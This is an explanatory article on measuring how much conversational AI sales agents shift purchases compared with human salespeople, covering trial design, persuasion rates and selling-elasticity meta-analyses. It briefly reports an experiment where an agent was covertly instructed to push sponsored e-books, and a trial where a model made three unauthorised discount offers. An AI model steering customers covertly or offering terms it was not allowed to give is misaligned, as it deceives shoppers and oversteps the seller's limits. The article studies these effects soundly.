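# How much conversational AI agents shift purchasing compared with human salespeople

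## What counts as shifting a purchase?

A conversational agent is software that talks with customers in text or speech. Shops, hotels, language schools and many other businesses now use them to answer questions about products, recommend one and take the order, as shop assistants, telephone sellers and live-chat staff used to do. Older agents followed a script. Most of those built since 2023 run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes each reply anew. One of the most widely used is Amazon's shopping assistant, launched as Rufus in 2024 and renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Amazon says it had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

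Whether conversational AI agents shift purchasing more than human salespeople do depends heavily on what one counts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company's shopping assistant, Rufus, would bring in over 10 billion dollars a year in "incremental" sales (Smith, 2025, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*). Experimenters report the share of people who buy, the revenue, or how often people pick one product over another. Studies of human sales forces often use selling elasticity, the percentage change in sales associated with a one per cent change in selling effort. Comparing these figures requires knowing what each one measures and against what baseline.

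### The same conversation, different sales

Suppose a web shop sells a plain kettle for €40 and a better one for €60. A visitor asks the shop's agent which to get. The agent asks how many people live in the house and recommends the €60 kettle, and the visitor buys it. The agent's contribution depends on what the visitor would have done without it, but the shop's records contain only the chat and the sale that followed.

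If the visitor would not otherwise have bought a kettle at all, the agent produced an added purchase, worth the full €60 in revenue. If the visitor had already decided on the plain €40 kettle, the sale is a redirected purchase, and the agent increased the shop's revenue by only €20. If the visitor had planned to buy the €60 kettle on payday, a week later, the agent only brought the purchase forward, and by the end of the month the shop has gained nothing.

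Whether a sale counts as added also depends on whether it is judged from the seller's side or the buyer's. If a shop sells a kettle to a visitor who would otherwise have bought one from a rival, the shop gains a sale, but the visitor's total spending hardly changes. Researchers who track orders on only one site cannot distinguish such a sale from a purchase the visitor would not otherwise have made anywhere. In most of the experimental evidence, an "added" sale therefore means one added for the seller.

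An agent can redirect purchases without clearly adding to them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had about 2,000 people choose a book using either a search page or a language-model agent. An agent instructed to push the sponsored titles greatly raised the share of people who picked one. At the end, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no clear sign that the agent made more people want a book.

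### Conversion, revenue and percentage points

Suppose the kettle shop now runs a proper trial, randomly assigning half of 20,000 visitors to pages with the agent and the other half to pages without it.

| | No agent | Agent offered |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Visitors who write to the agent | 0 | 1,000 |
| Buyers of the €40 kettle | 150 | 120 |
| Buyers of the €60 kettle | 150 | 220 |
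| Conversion rate | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Total revenue | €15,000 | €18,000 |
| Revenue per visitor | €1.50 | €1.80 |

The conversion rate, which is the share of visitors who buy, rose from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent. That is a rise of 0.4 percentage points, or about 13 per cent in relative terms. The two figures leave very different impressions, and company announcements tend to favour the relative one. For the same percentage-point gain, the relative figure is larger when fewer people were buying to begin with.

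Revenue per visitor is total revenue divided by the number of visitors, including the great majority who buy nothing. Here it rose by 20 per cent, more than conversion did, because a larger share of buyers chose the €60 kettle. The totals in the table could mean that 40 people who would have bought nothing bought the €60 kettle and another 30 switched to it from the plain one. They could also mean that the 40 new buyers all bought the plain kettle and 70 other people switched to the €60 one. A randomised trial therefore gives the net number of added purchases directly, but totals like these only put limits on the number of redirected ones.

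*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model agent on a large cross-border shopping platform, with about 44,000 customers who had asked a question before buying. The agent raised conversion from roughly 6.0 to 7.3 per cent, an increase of 1.31 percentage points, or 21.7 per cent in relative terms. The average cart of those who bought was 4.5 per cent smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so nearly all the measured gain in sales came from more people buying. Multiplying the two changes (1.217 times 0.955) gives about 1.16, which matches the 16.3 per cent rise in sales per customer that the study reports.

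Neither measure shows whether a purchase was merely early. If 25 of the kettle shop's 40 extra buyers would have come back later in the month, the gap between the groups shrinks to 15 once the shop has followed everyone for that month. The remedy is a long window and a fixed assignment. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, kept each visitor to 100 websites in the same group for up to five months and counted orders over the whole period, so a purchase that moved from July to June made no difference to the total. (Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent in that trial.)

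Amazon's $10 billion figure rests on weaker evidence. The company credits the assistant with purchases up to seven days after a customer has used it, and Smith mentions no comparison with similar customers who lacked it. A seven-day window alone includes purchases that the assistant added, redirected, or brought forward, as well as those that would have happened in the same way without it.

### Everyone offered against everyone who chatted

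In the kettle trial, 120 of the 1,000 visitors who wrote to the agent bought something (12 per cent), compared with 220 of the 9,000 who ignored it (2.4 per cent). This fivefold difference alone does not show that the agent shifted any purchases, because visitors chose whether to use it.

Shoppers who wrote to the agent were five times as likely to buy as those who didn't, but the agent explains little of that gap. People ask detailed questions about kettles when they are already close to buying one. Random assignment made the two groups of 10,000 alike, so if the agent has no effect on people who ignore it, all 40 extra buyers must be among the 1,000 who wrote. Of those 1,000, 120 bought, so about 80 would have bought without the agent. The agent therefore raised their conversion from 8 to 12 per cent, which is a large effect but far less than fivefold. Amazon states that customers who use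 its assistant are over 60 per cent more likely to buy on that shopping trip. That figure compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who did not, so it doesn't show how much of the difference the assistant caused.

The safe comparison is the one in the table, between everyone the shop offered the agent and everyone it did not. Statisticians call the result an intention-to-treat effect. It is smaller than the effect on the people who chat because it averages them with all those who never do: 4 percentage points among the tenth of visitors who wrote come to 0.4 points across all visitors. Fang and colleagues had a similar case when the platform sent machine-written advertising messages to only about 40 per cent of the customers in the treatment group. The effect across that whole group was 1.6 per cent. Dividing by 0.4 gives 4 per cent for the customers who actually received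 such a message, provided that chance decided who did. (Neither figure is distinguishable from zero in that trial, so this is only an illustration of the method.)

Dividing the overall effect by the share of visitors who chatted gives the wrong answer for relative effects. The shop's conversion rose by 13 per cent and a tenth of its visitors chatted, so the division gives 133 per cent, but the agent made the chatters only 50 per cent more likely to buy. Chatters would have supplied 80 of the 300 buyers without any help, and the division wrongly treats them as average visitors. Tannenbaum does the same division, turning a 10.0 per cent rise in revenue per visitor into 123.9 per cent for the 8 per cent of visitors who wrote to the agent, and rightly warns that the larger number is not a causal effect.

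Researchers sometimes want to compare only engaged visitors, meaning those who send at least one message. But the type of agent being tested may affect who engages. A greeting from a named employee may draw different people than a greeting from a machine, and any difference in sales could then come from the people. Tannenbaum avoided this problem when comparing two language models, because both used the same chat window and greeting, and visitors wrote their first message before either model had produced any text. The engagement rates were 8.07 and 8.06 per cent. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the comparison with human staff, whose chat window looked different from the start.

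### The persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising, campaigning and the news media had the same trouble with unlike numbers, and they settled on a common unit. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced it in 2007 to work out how many American viewers the Fox News channel had won over to the Republican party. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, then used it to line up studies of consumers, voters and donors. The persuasion rate estimates, among the people a message reaches who would not otherwise have acted, the share whom it moves to act:

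$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group whom the message reached, and $y_0$ is the share who would act with no message at all. Researchers usually cannot observe $y_0$, so they use $y_C$ instead. For the kettle shop, the difference in outcome is 0.034 minus 0.030, or 0.004. The difference in exposure is 0.10, because a tenth of the treatment group chatted with the agent and nobody in the control group could. Dividing 0.004 by 0.10 gives 0.04, and dividing that by 0.97, the share who would not have bought without the agent, gives 0.041. So roughly 4 in every 100 people who talked to the agent and would not otherwise have bought a kettle did so because of it.

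The last step hardly changes the result for shopping, because few visitors would buy anyway, but it can change it a lot for elections. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If the mailing reached only 10 per cent of voters, and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, its persuasion rate is 50 per cent.

Researchers have the most discretion in deciding who counts as exposed. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers when they counted anyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11 to 28 per cent when they counted only people who had watched for a full half hour. Both calculations used the same votes. For a sales agent, exposure could mean that the chat button appeared on the page, the visitor read the greeting, or the visitor wrote back. The persuasion rate rises with each narrower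 definition.

Jun and Lee (2018) raise a more basic difficulty in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. They define the persuasion rate strictly, as the probability that a person who would not have acted without the message acts with it. The usual formula takes its first fraction from the people the message reached and its second from everybody, so when people differ, the result need not be the true rate for any group. The common approximation can even exceed 100 per cent. In the kettle shop the error is small, since the formula gives 4.1 per cent and the strict rate is 4.3 per cent (40 of the 920 chatters who were not going to buy). But in the published version of the paper, they conclude that the usual measure often runs too high as an estimate for the whole population. One likely reason is that people who choose to listen are easier to persuade than people who don't. Calculating the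 strict rate from a trial also requires assuming that the message puts nobody off. If a pushy agent wins ten buyers and drives away four, only the net gain of six shows up in the results.

Jun and Lee also offer a version of the rate for cases with more than two possible actions. Among people who would otherwise have voted for another candidate, it measures the share that the message moved to the favoured one. If buying nothing is treated like staying at home, and the promoted kettle like the favoured candidate, this becomes a rate of redirected purchases. The ordinary rate for the promoted kettle combines redirected purchases with purchases by people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

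Salvi and colleagues use "Persuasion Rate" for the share of shoppers who picked a sponsored book. It is better called a sponsored-choice rate, because it includes shoppers who would have picked that book anyway. A fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so shoppers choosing blindly would produce a rate of 20 per cent. The word "persuasion" can also mislead because the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it for messages that inform as well as messages that merely charm, but not for monetary incentives. By their definition, an agent persuades if it makes a sale by truthfully answering a question about a kettle's capacity, but not if it does so by offering a discount.

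### Compared with whom?

All these measures are differences, so the choice of baseline can determine the answer. Tannenbaum compared one agent with several alternatives over the same period. Against pages with no agent, it raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent. Against the sites' own live-chat staff, the share of engaged visitors who bought (or booked, or left their details as a serious prospect) differed by 0.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 5 per cent worse to 6 per cent better. The first comparison is relevant to a shop that has no sellers. The second, which suggests that the agent sells about as well as existing staff, is relevant to a shop thinking of replacing them. Those staff were ordinary employees with a median of 25 months in the job. The study's more experienced sellers, who had worked for five years or more, dealt only with a simulated customer.

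Fang and colleagues found the same pattern. Their 16.3 per cent gain is relative to no service, and they found no significant difference between the agent and human replies. Customers in the "no service" group had asked a question and received an automatic notice that nobody was available. Some may have left in annoyance, which would exaggerate the agent's effect. Fang and colleagues ran the further comparisons partly to address this concern.

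A search page provides a different baseline. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the search page placed sponsored titles near the top, yet people chose them only 22.4 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. Comparing an agent with that page is close to comparing it with no promotion at all. A retailer whose paid placements already work well should expect a smaller difference between an agent and its search page.

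### Scripts and language models

Experiments from before 2023 mostly tested scripted bots, which deliver lines written in advance and follow rules for which line comes after which answer. A scripted bot can give thousands of people the same good sales pitch word for word, but if a customer asks something its writer did not foresee, it gives a stock reply or none.

A language-model agent composes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so it can address an unusual question or objection in the customer's own terms and language. It can usually also use other software. The agents in Tannenbaum's trial could search the shop's catalogue, check stock, put an item in the cart and transfer the customer to a person. A result from a scripted bot is therefore evidence about one fixed pitch and how customers at the time felt about hearing it from a machine, and it may understate what a newer agent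 can do.

The newer agents, which use language models, can also make up discounts, whereas a scripted bot offers only those that somebody typed into it. Tannenbaum passed every reply through a filter that checked prices and discounts against the shop's data, but still counted three unauthorised offers from the general-purpose model in the trial.

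## How much do human salespeople add to sales?

Most of what researchers know about the effect of human sellers comes from firms' ordinary records, not from trials. Researchers compare a product's sales with the firm's spending on sellers across territories or months, and estimate how much sales change with spending, usually as a selling elasticity. Albers, Mantrala and Sridhar (2010), in *Personal selling elasticities*, gathered 506 such estimates from 88 data sets and found a mean of 0.34. At that mean, a firm that spends 10 per cent more on selling can expect about 3.4 per cent more sales.

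Whether extra sales effort is profitable depends on the firm's margin. A firm that sells €10 million of goods a year and spends €1 million on its sales force would spend €100,000 on another 10 per cent of effort and gain €340,000 in revenue. It profits if it keeps more than 29 cents of each extra euro after paying for the goods.

The 506 estimates were higher for products early in their life cycle, higher in Europe than in the United States, and lower in more recent years. They also depended on whether researchers measured sales or market share, followed the same units over time, and allowed for promotions and the lingering effect of past selling. After adjusting for such differences in method, Albers and colleagues put the mean at about 0.31.

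In *Dynamic and global drivers of salesperson effectiveness*, Claro, Ramos and Palmatier (2023) found a mean of 0.152, less than half the earlier figure, from 307 estimates in 48 studies published between 2009 and 2021. At that rate, the same €100,000 of extra effort would bring in €152,000. To break even, the firm would have to keep 66 cents of each extra euro of sales, which a software company may manage but a furniture shop probably won't.

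### Has selling become less effective?

Claro and colleagues argue that salespeople's effect on sales has shrunk because customers now look up for themselves what a seller used to tell them, more buying happens through digital channels, and tougher competition makes each sale harder to win. Their best evidence is a trend in their own sample. With the other recorded features of the studies held constant, the predicted elasticity falls from 0.255 for data from 2007 to between 0.11 and 0.12 for data from 2018 (the paper prints two slightly different figures for 2018).

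The drop from 0.34 to 0.152 is weaker evidence because the two averages cover different things. Albers and colleagues averaged responses to selling effort, such as spending on the sales force. Claro and colleagues included the number of calls a seller makes, but also hours of training, the number of accounts a seller manages, and how well connected the seller is to colleagues. There is no reason to expect sales to respond equally to one per cent more training and one per cent more calls. Claro and colleagues' estimates averaged 0.18 for individual sellers and 0.12 for teamwork, so leaving out the teamwork estimates closes little of the gap, and the 0.18 average still combines calls with training.

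Results from the two samples also differ for new products. Albers and colleagues found selling more effective early in a product's life. Claro and colleagues found the opposite, with a predicted elasticity of 0.183 for mature products and −0.072 for new ones. Taken literally, the negative elasticity means that extra selling reduces sales of a new product. That is hard to believe of selling in general, and an unusual mix of studies in the later sample is a more plausible explanation.

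The amount that salespeople add to sales has probably declined, since both teams found lower estimates in the later part of their data. But the 56 per cent fall that Claro and colleagues report is not a good measure of that decline.

### Firms send sellers where they expect sales

A firm that expects high sales in Lyon sends more salespeople there. If sales do rise, a simple regression attributes the whole increase to the salespeople, a problem economists call endogeneity. The problem is common. Jin and Lu (2021) recount in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Salespeople* that earlier researchers found drug companies sent too many sales representatives to the doctors who prescribed most, with little regard to whether the visits changed what those doctors prescribed.

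Claro and colleagues' results suggest that the resulting bias is large. Their model predicts an elasticity of 0.172 from studies that ignore the problem and 0.031 from studies that correct for it. At 0.031, the firm in the example would spend €100,000 to gain €31,000 of revenue, so it would lose money whatever its profit margin. But this compares different studies of different firms, and Albers and colleagues' full set of corrections lowered their mean only from 0.34 to 0.31, although some of those corrections may have cancelled each other out. It would be rash to treat 0.031 as the true effect of selling, but it is a good reason not to rely on 0.34.

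Selective reporting can inflate the averages further. Suppose advertising had no effect and researchers reported only positive, statistically significant results. The less precise a study was, the larger its estimate would have to be to reach significance, so reported effects across the literature would rise with their margins of error.

Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, looked for this pattern in 538 estimates of advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1% increase in advertising. A simple average of the estimates, the method of earlier meta-analyses, gave 0.09 in the short term and 0.14 in the long term. They also fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error and used it to predict the result of a perfectly precise study, one with a standard error of zero. This gave 0.0008 and 0.03, neither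 distinguishable from zero. The short-term line had a slope of 1.9, close to the roughly 2.3 expected if advertising had no effect and every reported estimate were positive and significant.

On this evidence, advertising has some effect on sales. Korkames and colleagues' preferred model gives elasticities from 0.003 to 0.10, with the highest for cases such as internet advertising of new entertainment products. They also say their corrected averages agree better with randomised trials of advertising than the old averages did.

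Meta-analyses of advertising had reported smaller and smaller elasticities over the decades, much as the average elasticity for selling fell from 0.34 to 0.152. Korkames and colleagues attribute most of the advertising decline to better methods of meta-analysis, an explanation directly relevant to the selling figures. The elasticities in the underlying advertising studies had, if anything, risen slightly.

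It is unclear how much of this applies to human sellers. A fivefold cut, like the one for advertising, would bring 0.34 below 0.07, but the estimate for selling may not need so large a correction. Claro and colleagues' main model controls for whether a study was published but not for its precision, so it cannot reveal the same pattern. In their sample, published studies had lower elasticities (0.124) than unpublished ones (0.243), the reverse of what one would expect if journals were rejecting small effects. This isn't much reassurance, because Korkames and colleagues found a similar reversal for advertising alongside strong signs of selection. They suggest that the selection may happen before papers reach journals.

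### A drinks maker's rule for placing sellers

A better estimate requires sellers to be assigned to stores for reasons unrelated to expected sales. Jin and Lu came close to this in a Bank of Canada working paper. They obtained the records of a Chinese maker of chilled juice, yogurt and coffee, along with its rule for deciding which supermarkets got a seller. The data cover 231 stores in and around Shanghai and other cities of south-east China from January 2018 to July 2019. The sellers wore the supermarket's uniform and recommended the maker's drinks to shoppers. They also sorted the freezers, tracked stock and added drinks close to their sell-by date to bundles as extras.

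The rule was based on the maker's monthly revenue from each store. A store got no seller below a certain threshold, one above it, and two above three times the threshold. The maker followed the rule closely, though not perfectly. Jin and Lu first estimated how likely each store was to have a seller, given its revenue in each of the previous three months and whether that revenue had crossed the threshold. They then used this predicted likelihood, instead of actual staffing, to explain the current month's revenue, holding past revenue constant. This is similar to comparing two stores with nearly equal revenue, one just above the threshold and one just below it.

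By this method, the first seller raised the maker's revenue from a store by 16.2 per cent, and a second seller added a further 10.6 per cent. On average, the sellers brought in revenue of about four times their pay, so they covered their cost if the maker's margin was around 25 per cent.

Other methods give very different estimates from the same records. When the only corrections are for city and month, a store with one seller appears to bring in more than two and a half times the revenue of a store with none. When Jin and Lu adjusted for past revenue but did not use the rule, the first seller's effect was about 5 per cent. When they compared each store only with itself, as sellers came and went, it was below 1 per cent and indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that the maker favoured promising stores whose revenue was temporarily low, which would hide the sellers' effect in the last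 two comparisons. That is plausible, and the same-store comparison also rests on little data, because the maker deliberately changed a store's staffing only 47 times. Still, the 16.2 per cent depends on the assumption that crossing the line changed only the staffing. If the maker also ran more promotions in stores above the line, the estimate includes the effect of those promotions.

The margins of error are also wide, from about 6 to 26 per cent for the first seller and from about 2 to 19 per cent for the second. They overlap so much that the diminishing return is a reasonable inference but not firmly established. Jin and Lu suggest the pay scheme as one explanation. A seller working alone received the full commission, but two sellers in the same store each received 75 per cent of it. Sellers with a colleague earned 19 per cent less commission and worked about one day less a month.

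Going from one seller to two doubles the selling effort, so a 10.6 per cent rise in revenue implies an elasticity of about 0.15, close to Claro and colleagues' average. With such wide margins of error the match is partly luck, but it makes 0.15 look more believable than 0.34 for this kind of selling.

Jin and Lu measured one maker's wholesale revenue, so their figure doesn't show whether shoppers bought more. If a seller persuaded a shopper to buy the maker's yogurt instead of a rival's, the full sale counted as a gain for the maker, though the supermarket may have gained nothing. The maker's own representatives also placed the stores' orders, so the revenue reflects deliveries to stores rather than purchases by shoppers.

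### Live chat with human staff

The closest human counterpart to a conversational AI agent is an employee who answers shoppers' questions in an online chat window. In *Impact of Live Chat on Purchase in Electronic Markets*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2019) used records from Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, of people looking at Apple and Samsung tablets between March and June 2013. Shoppers who start a chat are already keener to buy, so the researchers modelled the decisions to chat and to buy together. After that correction, chatting raised the probability of buying a tablet by 15.99 per cent.

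A 10 per cent chance of buying would go up to 11.6 per cent if that rise is relative, or to 26 per cent if it is in percentage points. INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, used a headline that fits the relative reading, *New Research Shows Live Chats Can Increase Sales by Nearly 16%* (2020). Either way, the figure describes people who chatted, not all visitors. Shoppers were not randomly assigned to chat, so the result is only as reliable as the model of who chose to do so.

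Tan and colleagues also found that sellers with low feedback scores gained more from chatting than those with high scores, which suggests that chat can partly substitute for a good reputation. Sun, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Effect of Live Chat on Traffic-to-Sales Conversion*, studied Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace for small traders, and found that chat raised conversion more where the product page was less informative. This would make sense if chat works largely by answering questions. But chat also raised conversion more for products with higher ratings or lower prices, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that it persuades as well as informs. A shop with thorough product pages should probably expect a smaller gain from chat, whether buyers talk to a person or an AI agent.

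### More staff on the shop floor

Staff absences offer another way to avoid the endogeneity problem in physical shops. Managers schedule more staff for busy days, so staffing and sales rise together, but employees call in sick for reasons unrelated to how many customers will come. In *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, Marshall Fisher, Santiago Gallino and Serguei Netessine used such gaps between planned and actual staffing to estimate how revenue at each store of a large specialty retailer responded to staffing. They checked the predictions by changing staffing in a few test stores, then put new staffing levels in place at 168 stores. Over six months, revenue rose by 4.5 per cent, and the retailer's annual profit rose by nearly $7.4 million.

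Netessine told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that an extra dollar of labour has a negative effect in some stores and a huge positive one in others. The stores with most to gain had high potential demand, experienced managers and competitors close by. The link with nearby competition suggests that part of the added revenue came from those competitors. The 4.5 per cent figure also depends on putting staff where they sell most, so a retailer that hired more people everywhere should expect less for its money.

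The clothing chain Gap ran a randomised trial in the San Francisco and Chicago areas, described in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018). It assigned 19 stores to a package of changes and 9 to carry on as before. Managers in the first group gave staff steadier shifts, let them swap shifts through an app, and offered a core team a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Some stores also got extra staff at times when the researchers expected it to raise sales. The 2018 paper reports a 7 per cent rise in median sales over 35 weeks. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, reports a 3.3 per cent rise, with 1.8 per cent less labour.

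So sales rose even though the stores used fewer hours of work overall. According to a summary of the trial by Pacific Community Ventures, a non-profit organisation, the extra staffing raised weekly sales in small stores by 10 per cent, with more visitors buying and more items in each purchase. But Gap spent only about $31,200 on the extra staffing, while the whole package added an estimated $2.9 million in revenue. Knowledge at Wharton also covered an older study by Fisher, Netessine and a colleague, which linked each extra dollar of payroll to between $4 and $28 of sales. Even at $28, the extra hours would account for less than a third of the gain. Williams and colleagues think much of the improvement in productivity came from keeping experienced sales staff, who stayed longer in the stores with steadier schedules. If they are right, the experience of sales staff can matter more than their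 number.

### Weak and strong sellers

In *Does Online Training Work in Retail?*, Fisher, Gallino and Netessine also followed more than 50,000 sales associates who had access to short online courses about the products they sold. One of the researchers reported the raw comparison in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. Associates who had completed one course sold 69 per cent more than those who had completed none, and those who had completed six or more sold 123 per cent more.

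The courses explain very little of this gap. After separating the effect of training from differences between associates, the researchers found that each course raised an associate's sales rate by 1.8 per cent. Six courses would then add about 11 per cent, less than a tenth of the raw gap. Most of the rest must come from differences between the sellers and between their workplaces, since ambitious staff in busy departments presumably take more courses.

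The courses were mostly about particular brands, which paid for them. Sales of the featured brand rose most, but the trained associates also sold more of other brands. At least some of the gain therefore seems to come from extra or larger purchases, rather than from customers switching brands.

The raw gap is more useful for comparing an AI agent with "a human salesperson". If associates with no courses average 100 in sales, those with six or more average 223. An AI agent that sold 150 in the same position would sell 50% more than the first group's average and about a third less than the second's. The best and worst individuals must be further apart than these group averages, although some of the difference comes from better shifts and busier stores rather than better selling.

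## What do adaptive selling and trust contribute?

Sales researchers have spent decades asking what strong sellers do that weak ones don't. One of their main answers is adaptive selling. *Knowledge, Motivation, and Adaptive Behavior* (Weitz, Sujan and Sujan, 1986) defines this as changing sales behaviour, within a conversation or from one customer to the next, in response to what the seller perceives about the situation. Another is that strong sellers earn their customers' trust. Researchers have mostly measured how adaptiveness and trust correlate with performance, and have much less often tested whether either one causes it.

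### One conversation, step by step

In 1978, Weitz divided a sales conversation into five steps. The seller forms an impression of the customer, chooses a strategy, delivers the message, judges the reaction and adjusts.

Suppose a woman walks into an appliance shop and starts reading the energy labels on the washing machines. The seller guesses that she cares about running costs, so he shows her a €700 machine and tells her how much it would save on electricity in a year. She nods, but asks whether it is loud. He asks why, and she says it will stand next to a baby's bedroom. Realizing that his first impression was incomplete, he stops talking about electricity and shows her a quieter machine that costs €620. He runs its spin cycle for her, and she buys it.

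A seller with a fixed pitch would have kept talking about electricity. If the woman would have left without buying, adapting gained the shop a €620 sale. If she would have bought the €700 machine anyway, adapting cost the shop €80 in revenue, though she is probably happier with the cheaper machine. Adaptive selling can therefore help the customer without raising the shop's sales.

Weitz, Sujan and Sujan argued that adapting well takes both knowledge and motivation. An experienced seller remembers many types of customer, the clues that identify each type, and an approach that suits it. A novice who knows only two types will adapt badly, even if motivated. Motivation affects what sellers do after a failure. Those who blame a lost sale on the wrong approach try a different one next time, while those who blame a lack of effort push the same approach harder. Adapting also takes time and attention,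 so it should be most worthwhile where customers differ a lot and orders are large.

According to research described in the Keller Center's *Applying Adaptive Selling Techniques*, sellers vary the product they recommend, their arguments, their communication style and their body language. A text-only agent can vary the first three.

### Measuring adaptiveness by questionnaire

Researchers rarely observe these steps directly. They usually ask sellers to describe themselves, most often with ADAPTS, a questionnaire Rosann Spiro and Weitz published in 1990. Sellers rate their agreement with 16 statements on a seven-point scale. The statements cover whether the seller believes that different customers need different approaches, feels confident using several, feels confident changing approach midway, knows which approach fits which situation, gathers information about customers, and actually varies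 the approach.

Only the last two of these describe behaviour. The others concern beliefs, confidence and knowledge, so a seller who admires flexibility but treats everyone alike could get a respectable score. Later researchers produced an 11-item version that separates beliefs from behaviours, and a short version that yields a single score. Chakrabarty, Brown and colleagues (2004) compared the three versions in *Analysis and recommendations for the alternative measures of adaptive selling*, using a panel of expert judges and a national sample of industrial salespeople, and recommended the short one. All three rely on sellers' own reports.

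### How closely adaptiveness goes with performance

In *Drivers of sales performance*, Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal (2010) pooled 71 correlations between adaptiveness and performance, covering 14,547 salespeople. After they corrected for unreliable measurement and gave larger samples more weight, the average was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that adaptiveness predicts performance perfectly.

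Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Here 0.27 squared is 0.073, so differences in adaptiveness account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance between sellers. Other factors, including luck, account for the rest. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 per cent of the more adaptive half of sellers perform above the median, compared with 41 per cent of the less adaptive half.

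Verbeke and colleagues also give an interval from 0.00 to 0.59, which they label a 95 per cent confidence interval. It is far too wide to be the margin of error for an average of 71 results, which should be only about 0.04 either way, but it matches the spread of results between studies. On that reading, adaptiveness explains none of the variation in some settings and about a third in others, which fits the idea that adapting helps only where customers differ.

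In addition to the elasticities described earlier, Claro and colleagues pooled correlations from 328 studies published between 2009 and 2021. They combined adaptive selling with interpersonal skills and selling-related knowledge as "selling skill", so they have no separate figure for it. The table shows the two sets of results side by side.

| Characteristic of the seller | Source | Average correlation with performance | Variation explained |
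|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | Verbeke and colleagues | 0.27 | 7% |
| Selling-related knowledge | Verbeke and colleagues | 0.28 | 8% |
| Cognitive aptitude | Verbeke and colleagues | 0.23 | 5% |
| Selling skill, including adaptiveness | Claro and colleagues | 0.32 | 10% |
| Aptitude (abilities and lasting traits) | Claro and colleagues | 0.33 | 11% |
| Motivation | Claro and colleagues | 0.24 | 6% |

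Adaptiveness is therefore one of the better single predictors of sales performance, but knowledge of products and customers correlates with performance just as strongly.

George Franke and Jeong-Eun Park found a similar range in their 2006 meta-analysis of adaptive selling and customer orientation, which means putting the customer's needs first. They combined 155 samples with more than 31,000 salespeople and calculated 28 average correlations between these traits, performance, job satisfaction and other characteristics. The highest was 0.35, which means the two characteristics shared 12 per cent of their variation.

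### Self-ratings, managers' ratings and sales records

"Performance" in these studies can mean the seller's own rating, the manager's rating, or a figure from the firm's records such as revenue. According to *The interplay between objective and subjective measures of salesperson performance*, most studies use either ratings or records, and few combine them. Kerr and Marcos-Cuevas (2024), in *Reclaiming the contingent nature of the determinants of salesperson performance*, analysed 936 effects from 150 studies and found that how researchers measured performance significantly influenced how strongly it was associated with its supposed causes.

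Self-ratings are the most suspect, because the same person fills in both questionnaires. A confident seller may give herself high marks for both flexibility and results. If confidence accounts for a quarter of the variation in each score and the scores have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.25, almost the average that Verbeke and colleagues found, even though adapting has no effect on sales.

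Several results suggest that sellers' flattering self-image doesn't fully explain the link between adaptive selling and performance. Verbeke and colleagues found that the link was about equally strong in studies that used self-ratings and studies that used managers' ratings. It was somewhat weaker in studies that used objective records, but that difference could be due to chance. In Franke and Park's model, adaptive selling was associated with higher performance on all three measures. But customer orientation was associated with higher performance only when sellers rated themselves, as we would expect if the link came from a flattering self-image.

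*Customer-directed selling behaviors and performance* also provides supporting evidence from individual firms. It compared 524 salespeople's scores on four established selling questionnaires with self-rated and objective measures of performance at three firms. ADAPTS and a questionnaire on selling skills predicted performance better than the other two. Scores on ADAPTS and the skills questionnaire also interacted in predicting objective performance, so the value of adaptiveness seems to depend on the seller's other skills. For example, a seller who notices that a customer worries about noise also needs to know which machine is quiet.

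Other findings are less favourable. Claro and colleagues found weaker correlations in studies that collected data from both sides of a relationship than in those that relied on a single source. Correlations were also weaker in larger studies and stronger in published ones, although they were weaker in the most highly ranked journals. Selective reporting could explain the patterns for study size and publication, as it seems to for advertising. These results cover all the seller characteristics they studied, so they don't show how much adaptive selling in particular is affected. *Adaptive Selling And Sales Performance*, which used questionnaires from retail salespeople, their customers and their managers, concluded that questions about the efficacy of adaptive selling remained open.

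Managers' ratings are also an unreliable substitute for sales records. Verbeke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that objective sales account for less than half of the variation in those ratings. A meta-analysis by Andrew Vinchur, Jeffery Schippmann and colleagues (1998) found that general cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of salespeople but only 0.04 with their actual sales. Managers may value clever employees for other good reasons, such as helping colleagues. But a firm that wants to know what a trait adds to revenue should give most weight to studies that measure revenue.

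### Does adapting cause the sales?

Even a real correlation between adaptive selling and sales records would not show that adapting increases sales. Success may make sellers more adaptive, or at least more confident that they are, and several ADAPTS statements are directly about confidence. A seller with a rich territory meets more customers and so gets more practice at telling them apart. Clever, knowledgeable or enthusiastic sellers may both adapt more and sell more, even if adapting has little effect on sales.

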